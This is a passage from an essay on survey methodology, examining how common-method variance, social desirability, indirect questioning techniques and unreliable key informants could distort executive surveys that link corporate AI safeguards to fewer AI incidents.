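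Response styles are habits in filling out questionnaires, such as agreeing with most statements or choosing the ends of a scale. They tend to affect all of a person's answers alike, so an executive who agrees with "we monitor our AI systems" may also agree with "we have had problems with AI", which would hide any protective effect of monitoring. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a study of 14 consumer attitudes in which five response styles explained 27% of the differences in how strongly the attitudes correlated, raising some correlations and lowering others.

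The questionnaire's wording can also distort correlations. In another cited study, the average correlation between work stress and job satisfaction was 0.50, but fell to 0.21 once the effects of wording were removed. Respondents interpret vague questions by their own rules, and they may apply the same rule to several questions. For example, an executive who takes "incident" to mean only what reached the board will report few incidents, and she may also judge her controls by what reached the board.

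Podsakoff and colleagues expect the effects to be worst when respondents lack knowledge or motivation, and when questions are abstract or rely on memory. A top executive answering questions about all the AI systems at a company with more than $1 billion in revenue is likely to lack at least the necessary knowledge.

### Reports of practice that follow news of success

Experiments have shown that implicit theories can change what people report. In 1975 the psychologist Barry Staw had groups of students work on a financial puzzle. He then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly, although the groups had done about equally well. As Rosenzweig recounts, members who heard that their group had done well remembered it as more cohesive, with better communication and more openness to change.

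Staw's groups existed for only 30 minutes. McElroy (1979), in the doctoral thesis *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, points out that members had little to go on apart from the false result, and that Staw measured some characteristics with a single question. People who knew each other better might have trusted their own memories. Downey, Chacko and McElroy (1979), in *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance*, tested this by repeating the experiment with new groups and with groups of students who had worked together for 12 weeks. They reproduced Staw's result almost exactly in the new groups. Contrary to their expectation, shared history did not weaken the effect.

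The students may only have been going along with what the experimenter had told them. To check this, Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, gave observers of a work group no information about its performance. Observers who formed a better impression of the group's performance on their own also reported more good behaviour.

*The HR-Firm Performance Relationship* (Gardner, Wright and Gerhart, 2000) examined this question in surveys of companies. Human resources (HR) researchers had been making much the same argument that EY and IBM now make about AI. These researchers asked one informed manager per company about practices such as training and performance pay, and found that companies with more of these practices were more profitable. An increase of one standard deviation in the practices was typically associated with about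 20% higher profits.

Gardner and colleagues asked 36 executives and 72 graduate students to read about two imaginary companies, one performing well and one badly. The descriptions contained nothing about HR. The participants then estimated what percentage of each company's managers and professionals were covered by each of 11 HR practices. Their estimates averaged 73% for the successful company and 28% for the unsuccessful one. They also guessed that the successful company had 32 qualified applicants for each vacancy and the unsuccessful one had 11.

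The executives exaggerated the difference more than the students did, although Gardner and colleagues had expected the opposite because the students were less experienced. Executives from HR and from other departments gave similar answers. To check whether participants had guessed the purpose of the study, the researchers looked only at answers about the first company each person read about, which were given before anyone knew there would be a second. The gap remained. It also appeared among 29 more students who read about a single company and weren't told what the study was for. A journal later published a version of the paper with the same conclusion, that a company's performance may bias what informants report about its practices.

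Participants in this experiment had no facts to report, so their answers came entirely from their beliefs, whereas a real executive knows a fair amount about her own company. In a 1978 experiment that Gardner and colleagues describe, researchers varied both what a group really did and what observers heard about its success. Both affected the observers' reports, but the group's real behaviour affected them more. Gardner and colleagues also note that executives may believe in HR practices because they have seen them work. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the effect of HR practices, but not that the practices have no effect.

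The experiment suggests that taking incidents from official records may not fix the AI surveys. Most of the HR studies had already taken company performance from a source other than the manager who described the practices, but the manager could still know how the company had performed and adjust her account to fit. Similarly, an executive whose AI system was involved in a publicized incident will probably remember it even if the survey doesn't ask about incidents, and she may rate her company's controls more harshly than an executive at a luckier competitor rates identical ones. Gardner and colleagues think the problem is worst in large companies, where an HR director can't know what share of, say, 40,000 employees worldwide a practice covers and has to infer it from other information, such as the company's performance.

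### How much larger same-source correlations are

Podsakoff and colleagues gathered 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) to find out how much the source of ratings matters across ordinary studies. For each pair of variables, they compared the correlation when one person rated both with the correlation when a different person rated each.

The published results are labeled "percentage of inflation", which is easy to misread. The published 198% means that the same-source correlation was 1.98 times the different-source correlation, or 98% larger. The table gives all the results as ratios.

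| Predictor and outcome | Average ratio | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1.65 | 1.09 to 2.18 |
| Positive predictor, negative outcome | 1.98 | 0.78 to 2.81 |
| Both negative | 1.61 | 1.43 to 1.81 |
| Negative predictor, positive outcome | 2.51 | 1.01 to 3.48 |

Controls and incidents belong in the second row. If that row's average applied to the consultancy's survey, the correlation of −0.3 would shrink to about −0.15 with two sources. The row's range is very wide, though, and would put the two-source figure anywhere from −0.11 to −0.38. The −0.38 comes from a ratio below 1, which means that the correlation was weaker when one person supplied both answers. These averages are the best general guide available, but they come mostly from studies of psychological variables, such as job satisfaction and bad behaviour at work, which are unlike a company's access controls.

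Older estimates of the distortion are similar. The 2003 review by Podsakoff and colleagues found that one variable explained about 35% of the variation in another where common-method variance was present and about 11% where researchers had controlled for it. Those percentages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.59 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.8.

The two-source correlation can itself be too low, so the ratio doesn't measure how much a shared questionnaire exaggerates. In the worked example above, when the true correlation is 0.6, one questionnaire gives 0.49 and two unrelated sources give 0.25. The ratio is about 2, yet the single questionnaire is closer to the truth. When the true correlation is 0.2, the figures are 0.32 and 0.08, and the ratio is about 4. A second source may also know less. If a company's head of sales reported on its AI incidents, the correlation with the chief operating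 officer's list of controls would probably fall, partly because the head of sales knew less about the incidents.

### The "urban legend" dispute

Some methodologists think concern about common-method variance is overblown. In *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work*, Paul Spector (1987) examined several kinds of evidence, including comparisons of employees' self-reported absences with records, and found little sign of the problem, though he limited his conclusion to properly developed questionnaires. But two years later, Williams, Cote and Buckley analysed 11 matrices of people's perceptions of their jobs and attributed 25% of the variation to measurement method.

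Spector went further in the abstract of a later article, *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?* (2006), arguing that the idea that measuring variables with the same method automatically inflates their correlations has reached "the status of urban legend". If filling in a questionnaire were enough to make answers correlate, everything on a questionnaire would correlate with everything else. In the 2010 panel discussion, Spector advises researchers who face this criticism to point to near-zero correlations in their own data.

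This is a good argument against a universal method effect, but it does little to defend any particular correlation. Spector accepts that biases exist, but he ties them to particular combinations of methods and constructs, and wants critics to name the bias they suspect. If executives have no theory about whether AI monitoring goes with the age of a company's headquarters, their answers to those two questions will show no relationship. They very likely do have a theory about monitoring and incidents, so a near-zero correlation elsewhere in the questionnaire doesn't show that the correlation between those two is free of bias.

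Lance accepts that common-method variance inflates correlations, but he objects that people tend to forget that measurement error shrinks them at the same time. In a 1993 study of life satisfaction, he and a colleague found an average observed correlation of 0.30 and an estimated true one of 0.29, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Lance says in the panel discussion that this may have been a coincidence, and that nobody knows how often such cancellation happens.

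Lance's own later estimates show when measurement error can be expected to cancel the inflation from a shared method. In 2010, he and his colleagues analysed 18 matrices and attributed 40% of the variation to constructs and 18% to methods. With these shares and one shared method factor, the formula turns a true correlation of 0.3 into an observed 0.3, so the two effects cancel completely. But it turns a true correlation of zero into 0.18, because measurement error can only shrink a relationship that exists. Lance's point is reassuring for anyone who wants to know roughly how strong a known relationship is. But the AI surveys are supposed to show whether safeguards work at all, and if they don't, measurement error won't offset the inflation.

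The cancellation also disappears if an analyst corrects for random error alone. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the measures' reliability, here 0.65. Two unrelated variables that correlated at 0.24 in the raw answers would then have a corrected correlation of 0.37.

Bozionelos and Simmering (2022), in *Methodological Threat or Myth?*, make the broadest case for the sceptics. They reviewed 1,710 studies from ten years of HR research in six journals and found that the studies' checks for common-method bias seldom detected any. This is less reassuring if checks such as Harman's test miss bias that is there, or if journals turn away papers that fail them.

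They also rely on a 2016 simulation by Fuller and colleagues, who created data with known true correlations and added method variance until the results became misleading. With measures of typical reliability, correlations were inflated only when the method accounted for more than 60% of the variation, far above the 24% average. That threshold can't hold in general, because under the formula any shared method variance inflates the correlation between two unrelated variables, and a 24% share is more than enough to produce a statistically significant result in a survey of 500.

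Part of the disagreement is over the word "bias", which Bozionelos and Simmering reserve for distortion large enough to lead researchers to a wrong conclusion. By that definition, an observed correlation of 0.32 in place of a true 0.2 might not count as bias, but the difference would matter to a company deciding how much to spend on monitoring. They also suggest that the sources of distortion may cancel out, since respondents differ in their moods and theories. This seems less likely for AI safeguards, because hardly any executive can believe that safeguards cause incidents.

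Simulations indicate that common-method variance cannot by itself create an interaction, a pattern in which the relationship between two things depends on a third. IBM found such a pattern in its survey, where the link between AI agents and incidents depends on governance. General optimism would lower the number of reported incidents, but it wouldn't readily make that number depend more on agents where governance is weak. IBM's result is therefore harder to dismiss than a plain correlation between controls and incidents. It could still reflect an implicit theory if the executives believe that good governance lets a company run more agents safely, which is also the conclusion of IBM's report.

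## Social desirability: the pull towards answers that look good

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that look good, is one source of common-method variance. It can also distort a survey's averages without changing its correlations. Methodologists have devised several unusual ways of asking questions to avoid it.

### Impression management and self-deception

In *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984), the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided flattering answers into two kinds. In impression management, respondents knowingly give a more flattering answer than the one they believe, to look good to others. In self-deception, they believe the inflated answer. Paulhus compared people's scores on several desirability scales when they answered anonymously and publicly. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public, as one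 would expect if people were adjusting their answers for an audience.

*Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding* (Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) measured self-deception and impression management in 1,887 people in Sweden, including prison inmates, nurses and 344 managers. People scored higher on self-deception if they agreed with "I never regret my decisions", and higher on impression management if they denied sometimes telling lies. The two scores correlated at only 0.015, so people who scored high on one were about as likely as anyone else to score high on the other.

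The difference determines which remedies can work. A promise of anonymity may persuade the insurer's chief operating officer to disclose an incident she had meant to keep quiet, but it can't correct her sincere belief that the company has its AI under control.

Lying and social desirability overlap but are not the same. People also lie on questionnaires to finish sooner or to protect a trade secret. And an executive who ticks "monitoring" because somebody looks at the claims system twice a year is reading the question generously but not quite lying.

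Some respondents give wrong answers because they don't know the right ones, which is a different problem from wanting to look good. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) separates people who can't admit something even to themselves from people who don't make the effort to remember it. Both give wrong answers, but only the first group does so because the question is sensitive. If nobody told the chief operating officer about an incident, she can't report it even if her answers are confidential.

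Social desirability can also be a property of the question rather than a trait of the respondent. In a 1953 study that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, judges rated how desirable the statements in a personality test were, and their ratings correlated at 0.87 with the probability that test-takers endorsed those statements. Similarly, few executives would disagree with "we take AI safety seriously", whatever their temperament. Asking a respondent's colleague instead may not help, because a 2022 series of studies found that people's ratings of their peers were as susceptible to social desirability as their ratings of themselves.

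A person's general tendency to give answers that look good may matter less. *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research* (Vesely and Klöckner, 2020) pooled studies of environmental attitudes, intentions and behaviour, where people also like to look virtuous. Scores on social desirability scales correlated with the answers at only 0.06 to 0.11. A trait that correlates at 0.11 with each of two answers adds about 0.11 × 0.11, or 0.01, to the correlation between them. But these scales cover a person's own virtues, and an executive who is modest about herself may still give answers that protect her employer. Psychologists also disagree about whether the scales detect distortion or real differences in personality, such as conscientiousness.

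### When flattery changes a correlation

Suppose four companies fill in the consultancy's questionnaire, and their actual numbers of safeguards and incidents are unrelated. A company that flatters itself claims two extra safeguards and leaves out two incidents. Each cell below gives the number of safeguards, then the number of incidents.

| Company | Actual | Reported if all four flatter | Reported if only A and D flatter |
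|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| B | 4, 8 | 6, 6 | 4, 8 |
| C | 6, 4 | 8, 2 | 6, 4 |
| D | 6, 8 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Correlation | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

When all four companies flatter themselves equally, the averages are badly wrong, with reported safeguards rising from 5 to 7 and reported incidents falling from 6 to 4. The correlation stays at zero because every company keeps its position relative to the others. When only A and D flatter themselves, the correlation becomes −0.32, close to the consultancy's finding, even though the safeguards have no effect.

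Self-flattery creates a false correlation only if it affects both answers. If A and D exaggerated their safeguards but reported their incidents accurately, the correlation would still be zero. If there were a real correlation, one-sided exaggeration like this would shrink it, as random error does.

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with an indirect method across 30 years of studies, mostly on subjects such as voting, prejudice and drug use. They found that a question's sensitivity typically changed the share of people who admitted to something by less than 10 percentage points. That is tolerable for a survey that reports only averages, but less reassuring for one that reports correlations.

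Suppose that, of 100 companies, 50 have monitoring and 50 had an incident last year, with no relationship between the two. Twenty of the executives surveyed, spread evenly across the four combinations of monitoring and incidents, always claim monitoring and deny incidents. The survey will then show 60 companies with monitoring and 40 with incidents, so each average is off by 10 points. Of the 60 companies that claim monitoring, 20 report an incident (33%), compared with 20 of the other 40 (50%), so monitoring appears to cut the risk by a third. This is a bad case because the same 20 people distort both answers, but an executive who wants her company to look safe has reason to distort both.

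Flattering answers can also hide a real benefit of safety practices. If executives embellish only after a bad year, companies with few safeguards and many incidents will report more safeguards and fewer incidents than they had. Their answers will then look more like those of safe companies than accurate answers would.

### Why AI incidents are risky to admit

According to Blair and colleagues, social desirability bias requires four things. The respondent has in mind someone whose reaction matters, believes that person could work out her answer, thinks she knows which answer that person prefers, and expects to be worse off if she gives a different one. Questions about AI incidents can easily meet all four conditions, since customers, investors and regulators might all learn of the answer. The bias can also encourage people to report incidents, since a head of security who wants a larger budget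 has a reason to mention every one.

Frank answers may cost companies the most in court. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that recording AI incidents means documenting harm, which anyone suing for damages has to establish. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and has spent eight years hoping that companies would share their own records. A company's frank account of what went wrong could become evidence against it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant documents. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor sees the law on AI products moving in the same direction.

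He concludes that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them. Many collect "incident analogues" instead, such as user complaints and bug reports. He is an informed practitioner, but he did not measure how often companies avoid keeping records. If his explanation is right, much of the concealment happens before any questionnaire arrives, as it can with workplace injuries that never reach an employer's log. The chief operating officer may honestly report only three incidents because her staff filed another twenty as bugs.

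Employees have their own reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. A California law now protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company, but it does not cover answers to a researcher's questionnaire.

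### Anonymity and the threat of a check

The usual remedy is to make the survey anonymous, as EY did. People have less to fear from giving an answer that nobody can connect to them. But anonymity isn't always enough. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson asked people about their sexuality and anti-gay attitudes, and found substantial under-reporting of both even when the survey was anonymous and very private.

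Anonymity can also make answers less accurate. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Yphtach Lelkes and colleagues, 2012) reports three studies of college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led the students to admit to more undesirable things, but it consistently reduced accuracy, apparently because people take less care when nobody can hold them to their answers. This is a serious problem for a question about last year's AI incidents, because an executive has to call several departments to answer it properly and may not bother if her name isn't on the form.

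The opposite approach is to tell respondents that someone will check their answers. Hanmer, Banks and White told people in a nationally representative American sample that the researchers would compare their answers about voting with public records. Fewer people then falsely claimed to have voted.

A dice experiment supports the same conclusion. In *More is not always better* (2018), Höglinger and Jann offered online workers a $2 bonus for a lucky roll. In one game, participants privately predicted the roll and reported whether they were right. Only a sixth should have won, so the researchers could tell from the excess of winners that about 25% had cheated, but they couldn't identify the cheaters. In the other game, participants had to roll a six on a digital die, and it was obvious that the computer might record the result. About 5% cheated. When the researchers later asked participants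 directly whether they had cheated, roughly 10% of the cheaters in the first game confessed, compared with 70% in the second. People who cheat when they might be seen are probably unusual, so the possibility of a check may not explain the whole difference.

### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed protecting respondents by adding chance to their answers. Suppose each executive spins a spinner that only she can see. It has a 70% chance of landing on "my company had an AI incident last year" and a 30% chance of landing on "my company had no AI incident last year". She answers yes or no, and the researcher never learns which statement she was answering.

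The researcher can still work out the overall rate. If π is the share of companies that had an incident, yes answers come from the 70% of those companies that got the first statement and the 30% of the other companies that got the second:

share of yes answers = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π

If 42% say yes, then π = (0.42 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40 = 0.30, so 30% of companies had an incident. A single company's answer doesn't prove whether it had one. The chance of an incident is 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or 50%, among companies that say yes and about 16% among those that say no.

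Warner's method is less precise than a direct question. In a survey of 500 companies that found a rate of 30%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points with a direct question and about 11 with Warner's method, which would need some 3,600 companies to match the direct question. The loss of precision is worse when a survey is used to test whether safeguards work, because that means comparing groups. With 250 companies that have monitoring and 250 that don't, the incident rates would have to differ by more than about 22 points to be distinguishable from chance.

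### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a total. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and asks each person how many statements on a list are true, but not which ones. One group's list might contain four harmless statements about the company, such as "it opened a new office last year". The other group gets the same four plus "an AI system harmed a customer". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 implies that an AI system harmed a customer at 30% of the companies.

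The protection fails for anyone whose honest total would be zero or the maximum, since either total reveals their answer to every statement. List experiments are also imprecise. If the totals in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, two groups of 250 give a margin of error of around 18 percentage points. Blair and colleagues conclude that at typical sample sizes a direct question is far more accurate overall than a list experiment, even when the list experiment has no bias.

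List questions can still help where people misreport a lot. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick found in a national telephone survey that fewer Americans reported voting when it was one item on a list than when they were asked directly. Since surveys usually overstate turnout, the lower figure was probably closer to the truth.

### Tests against known answers

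The best evidence in favour of indirect questions comes from a 2011 referendum in Mississippi on amending the state's constitution to declare that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, 44% of likely voters said they would oppose the amendment, but 57.6% of votes were against it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later chose 19 counties where they expected embarrassment to be high, surveyed people who had voted there, and compared the answers with official results. Direct questions underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most counties. A list experiment did better, and randomised response did better still, with an error only a tenth as large in some comparisons.

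Others have had less success with randomised response. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tried it in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and concluded that respondents were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that they got better results because they included a practice round, which the earlier telephone survey didn't have.

When people misunderstand the procedure, they can appear to confess to things they never did. Researchers can easily miss these false positives, because they often assume that more admissions mean more honest answers. Höglinger and Jann could test this assumption because they knew who had cheated, at least in the second game. They tried three indirect techniques, including the crosswise model, a popular variant of randomised response. The crosswise model pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one,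 such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether the two answers are the same or different.

None of the three techniques beat direct questions overall. In the game where cheating was undetectable, the crosswise model came closest to the true cheating rate of 25%. Its estimate was just over 15%, while every other method's was less than 5%. It correctly identified nearly 30% of the cheaters, three times as many as the direct question did, but it also classified about 11% of the honest players as cheaters. In the other game, it overestimated the cheating rate by 8 points.

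Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found the same fault without needing to know anyone's true answer. They asked members of a German online panel about two things that almost none of them could have experienced. The crosswise model estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had suffered from Chagas disease, a tropical infection. With direct questions, both estimates were practically zero. Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, ran five experiments in a general population survey, and the crosswise model did not demonstrably reduce social desirability bias in any of them.

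The Mississippi results don't refute these findings, because county totals can't show whether individual answers were right. But when the error is more than 20 points, a technique can confuse some people and still improve the estimate. There may be less room for improvement with AI incidents, which about 8% of organisations reported in McKinsey's survey. If that were the true rate, and the crosswise model misclassified 11% of the other companies, the estimate would be about 18% even if every affected company answered perfectly. Anyone who uses these techniques on executives should also ask about an incident that can't have happened, as Höglinger and Diekmann did.

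### Bayesian truth serum

Another approach is to reward honesty without checking the answers. The economist Drazen Prelec devised one such method, the Bayesian truth serum, in which respondents answer a question about themselves and predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 20% of executives admit they hid an AI incident from a customer, and the typical prediction was 10%. Those who said yes score the natural logarithm of 20 ÷ 10, about +0.69, and those who said no score the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 90, about −0.12. Respondents receive a separate reward for accurate predictions.

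The method relies on the fact that people who have done something tend to think it is more common than people who haven't done it think it is. An executive who has hidden an incident will therefore expect the group to underestimate how many others have done the same, so she should expect the honest answer to score best.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on more than 2,000 American psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). They told one group that the size of a donation to charity would depend on how truthful the scoring judged their answers to be. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of those without the incentive. The figures were 22.5% and 15.6% for stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, and 66.5% and 63.4% for failing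 to report everything a study had measured. The incentive had more effect on practices that respondents considered harder to defend.

The researchers had no records to check these confessions against, but confusion is less likely to explain them than it is to explain the crosswise model's results, because the psychologists were answering plain questions. A larger doubt is whether the method would work on executives. A bigger donation to charity may persuade a psychologist to admit something embarrassing, but it would hardly persuade an executive to admit something that could get the company sued.

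### When the organisation is identifiable

Randomised response and list experiments protect respondents by making it hard to tell what any one of them did. A survey of 500 deployers is large enough that the spinner could, in principle, protect a company as well as it protects a person. But the company's lawyers would have to agree, and a cautious lawyer may prefer not to answer at all, because in the example above a yes raises the chance that the company had an incident from 30% to 50%.

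There are too few frontier developers for Warner's method to give a useful estimate. With five companies, the margin of error would be more than 100 percentage points. Researchers could instead question 200 employees of a single developer, which would bring the margin down to about 17 points, and nobody could tell what any one employee had said. But everyone would know which company the published result described. An employee who owns shares in the company or likes working there would be worse off if it looked bad, even if her own answer stayed private, and she can protect it by saying no whatever the spinner shows.

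## One person answering for a whole organisation

An executive can answer a survey honestly and still be wrong, because she may not know what each department does. When the insurer's chief operating officer reports that her company monitors its AI systems, she is describing work in departments she rarely visits. The claims team may read its alerts every morning, while the marketing team switched its alerts off in spring because there were too many. She bases her answer on company policy, which requires monitoring, and on a quarterly summary that lists both systems as monitored.

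An executive could describe a company's AI policy correctly without knowing what staff do. In EY's second survey, about a third of companies banned employees from building their own AI agents, but 12% of those companies said they couldn't see whether employees were doing it anyway. Among companies that allowed the practice, only half had a good view of it.

Methodologists call someone who reports on their own opinions or behaviour a respondent, and someone who reports on anything else an informant. Flynn, Pagell and Fugate (2017), in *Survey research design in supply chain management*, point out that the term "key informant" comes from ethnography, where an anthropologist would choose a few well-placed members of a community, get to know them over a long period and learn to allow for their biases. Survey researchers also rely on key informants but usually never meet them.

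### How far informants agree

Researchers can check informants by asking several people about the same organisation. Interrater reliability is how far those people agree, relative to the differences between organisations. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in single answers that comes from differences between organisations. In this invented example, two executives at each of four companies count their company's safeguards:

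| Company | First executive | Second executive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The first step is to measure the disagreement within companies. At A, each answer is 1 away from the company's average, so the variance is (1² + 1²) ÷ (2 − 1) = 2. The variance is also 2 at C and D, and it is 8 at B, so the average variance is 3.5.

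The four company averages have a variance of (2² + 0² + 0² + 2²) ÷ (4 − 1), or 2.67. Part of this comes from the disagreement, because averaging two answers only halves the error variance. Subtracting the remaining half, 1.75, leaves 0.92 for real differences between companies.

ICC = 0.92 ÷ (0.92 + 3.5) = 0.21

An ICC of 1 would mean that executives at the same company always agreed, and an ICC of 0 would mean that they were no more alike than executives from different companies. The ICC here is low, at 0.21, even though most pairs from the same company differ by only two safeguards out of ten, because the companies differ from each other by little more than that.

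A low ICC can therefore arise even when informants agree. In *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resource Decisions and Firm Performance*, Gerhart, Wright and colleagues (1998) asked HR managers at large companies what share of revenue went to the HR budget. Nearly every answer was zero to two decimal places. Managers agreed with people at other companies as well as with their own colleagues, and the ICC was 0.009. A question about AI monitoring would have the same problem if almost every company had such monitoring.

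### What Cronbach's alpha leaves out

Academic surveys more often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to different questions on a scale go together. If executives who tick "monitoring" also tend to tick "access limits" and "testing", alpha will be high. But alpha can also be high because some executives are generous and tick more of everything. With only one informant per company, their generosity looks the same as a real difference between companies, so alpha cannot reveal error that comes from the choice of person.

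Gerhart and colleagues measured both kinds of error for a scale of three questions about HR practices for hourly workers. Agreement between the questions was 0.75, but agreement between the people was 0.41. When they counted both sources of error, the reliability of one manager's score was 0.28. Even that was too high, because they had picked the three questions that worked best. With all ten of their questions, the estimate was never above zero.

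### Huselid and Becker's objections

This research began as a challenge to the HR surveys described earlier. The published study, *Measurement error in research on human resources and firm performance* (2000), which Gerhart wrote with three colleagues, covered 14 large companies. One informant's answer about a single practice had an average reliability of 0.16 for managerial jobs and 0.20 for hourly jobs, according to Wright, Gardner and colleagues (2000), in *Measurement Error in Research on Human Resources and Firm Performance*. A scale of 16 questions had a reliability of 0.21. A six-question scale built for maximum reliability reached 0.61, or 0.42 after the researchers also allowed for error from the questions.

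Mark Huselid and Brian Becker, who had run some of the best-known surveys in the field, replied that these results did not apply to their work. The 14 companies averaged more than 40,000 employees, against about 4,000 in Huselid's main sample, and were spread over so many businesses and countries that nobody could have described them accurately. The questions also differed from those in Huselid and Becker's recent surveys. Finally, they argued that averaging the answers of several informants could make the measure worse, because a senior vice-president of HR may know what the whole company does, while a vice-president of compensation knows mostly about pay.

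The 1998 draft, based on 41 HR managers at 12 companies, has some evidence on this last point. The managers agreed well on the ratio of employees to HR staff, with an ICC of 0.83. The ICC for payroll as a share of revenue was 0.71. Gerhart and colleagues argue that if the junior informants were ignorant, they should have been wrong about these figures too. But they acknowledge that companies regularly calculate and circulate such ratios. Hardly anyone calculates the percentage of employees covered by a grievance procedure, so a senior executive might still have known it better than her juniors. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check this.

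Gerhart and two co-authors replied in *Measurement error in research on the human resources and firm performance relationship* (2000) that none of the objections changed their conclusions. They added data from oil refineries, where informants agreed with each other more than at corporate headquarters but less than one might expect at a single site with standard procedures.

### Three further studies

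Wright and colleagues then tested the objections with three more sets of data. The table puts their results beside those of the original study.

| Organisations | Informants | Average for single questions | Whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 large companies (original study) | HR managers | 0.16 and 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 16 large corporations | Senior HR and line executives | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Commercial banks | HR director and an employee in the job | 0.16 | 0.21 (average of subscales) |
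| 33 units of a food service company | Employees in the same job | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Reliability for single questions was highest among the 16 corporations, averaging 0.42 but ranging from 0.03 to 0.99. The 0.99 was for a question about regular surveys of staff attitudes. All but one of the corporations reported very high coverage and the other reported very low, so that one company produced nearly all of the reliability. A similar question in the 1998 draft had scored 0.013. Wright and colleagues also suspect that the contact at each corporation, who chose the other informants, may have chosen like-minded colleagues.

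For the second study, researchers wrote to 1,050 American banks, many of them small, and asked about three jobs: teller, loan officer and personal trust officer. For each job, the HR director and someone who held it both described the practices. They agreed most on whether people in the job received bonuses based on profits (0.47). They did not agree at all on whether these employees would be the last to lose their jobs if the bank ran into trouble.

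The third study was meant to be a best case for reliability. The food service company split any business that grew beyond about 700 employees, so its units were small. Each had one site and the same six kinds of job. In 33 of these units, 3,445 employees answered mostly yes-or-no questions about their own jobs, such as whether they received a formal evaluation every year. A single employee's answers were still no more reliable than those of HR managers at the giant companies.

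This result is strong evidence against the idea that size was the only problem. But the study was less of a best case than it appears, for two reasons. Choosing similar units removes some of the differences between organisations, which tends to lower the ICC. The researchers also counted "I don't know" as "no", so they recorded a disagreement about the facts when one employee knew about a practice and a colleague had never heard of it.

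The HR directors of these units also filled in the questionnaire, which allows a rough test of whether senior informants know more. If a director's answers had been only as reliable as one employee's, her overall score should have correlated at about 0.5 with the average of the employees' scores. The actual correlation was 0.62, which supports Huselid and Becker's point about seniority. But on single practices, the directors did no better than an employee would have, with an average correlation of 0.30. Their answers matched their staff's fairly well on individual bonuses (0.64) and hardly at all on whether there was a fair complaints process (0.06).

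Wright and colleagues could not tell whether the directors were describing policies that never reached the shop floor or didn't know what happened there. Either would be a problem for an AI survey that treats an executive's tick next to "incident escalation" as evidence that employees know whom to call.

### What the error does to a result

Random error in a measure of HR practices makes any real relationship with profits look weaker, so the standard correction is to divide the estimated effect by the measure's reliability. In *Human Resources and Business Performance*, Gerhart (2005) applies this to the HR surveys, which typically found that performance was 20% better when practices increased by one standard deviation. He multiplies 0.70 for agreement between questions by 0.30 for agreement between people to get a total reliability of roughly 0.20. The corrected effect is then 20% ÷ 0.20,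 or 100%.

Gerhart thinks a doubling of performance is perhaps not credible. Part of the problem is that the effect is given per standard deviation of *reported* practices, which includes all the error. With a reliability of 0.20, that is more than twice as large as a standard deviation of actual practices. For a company one standard deviation above average in its actual practices, the corrected effect would be about 45%, which is still a lot to expect from training and performance pay.

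Huselid and Becker avoid this difficulty by rejecting the reliability estimates, which makes the correction much smaller. In *Strategic Human Resources Management* (2006), they put the effect of one standard deviation at 10% to 20% of a company's market value, based on five surveys of more than 3,200 companies. They regard gains of 70% or 80% as implausible, and say that recent work on measurement error has raised more questions than it answered. Gerhart raises another possibility, that the 20% was too high to begin with because some of the error was systematic. Managers at successful companies may report more good practices, for example because of the implicit theories described earlier. Becker and Huselid give more weight to the possibility that well-run companies also do well for reasons unrelated to HR.

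The same arithmetic applies to the consultancy's survey, where safeguards and incidents correlated at −0.3. Nobody has published how reliable these two measures are in the main AI surveys. If both reliabilities were 0.26, as for the HR scale at the 16 corporations, the corrected correlation would be −0.3 ÷ 0.26, or −1.15, which is impossible because a correlation can't be lower than −1. With informants this unreliable and purely random errors, a perfect negative relationship would produce an observed correlation of only −0.26.

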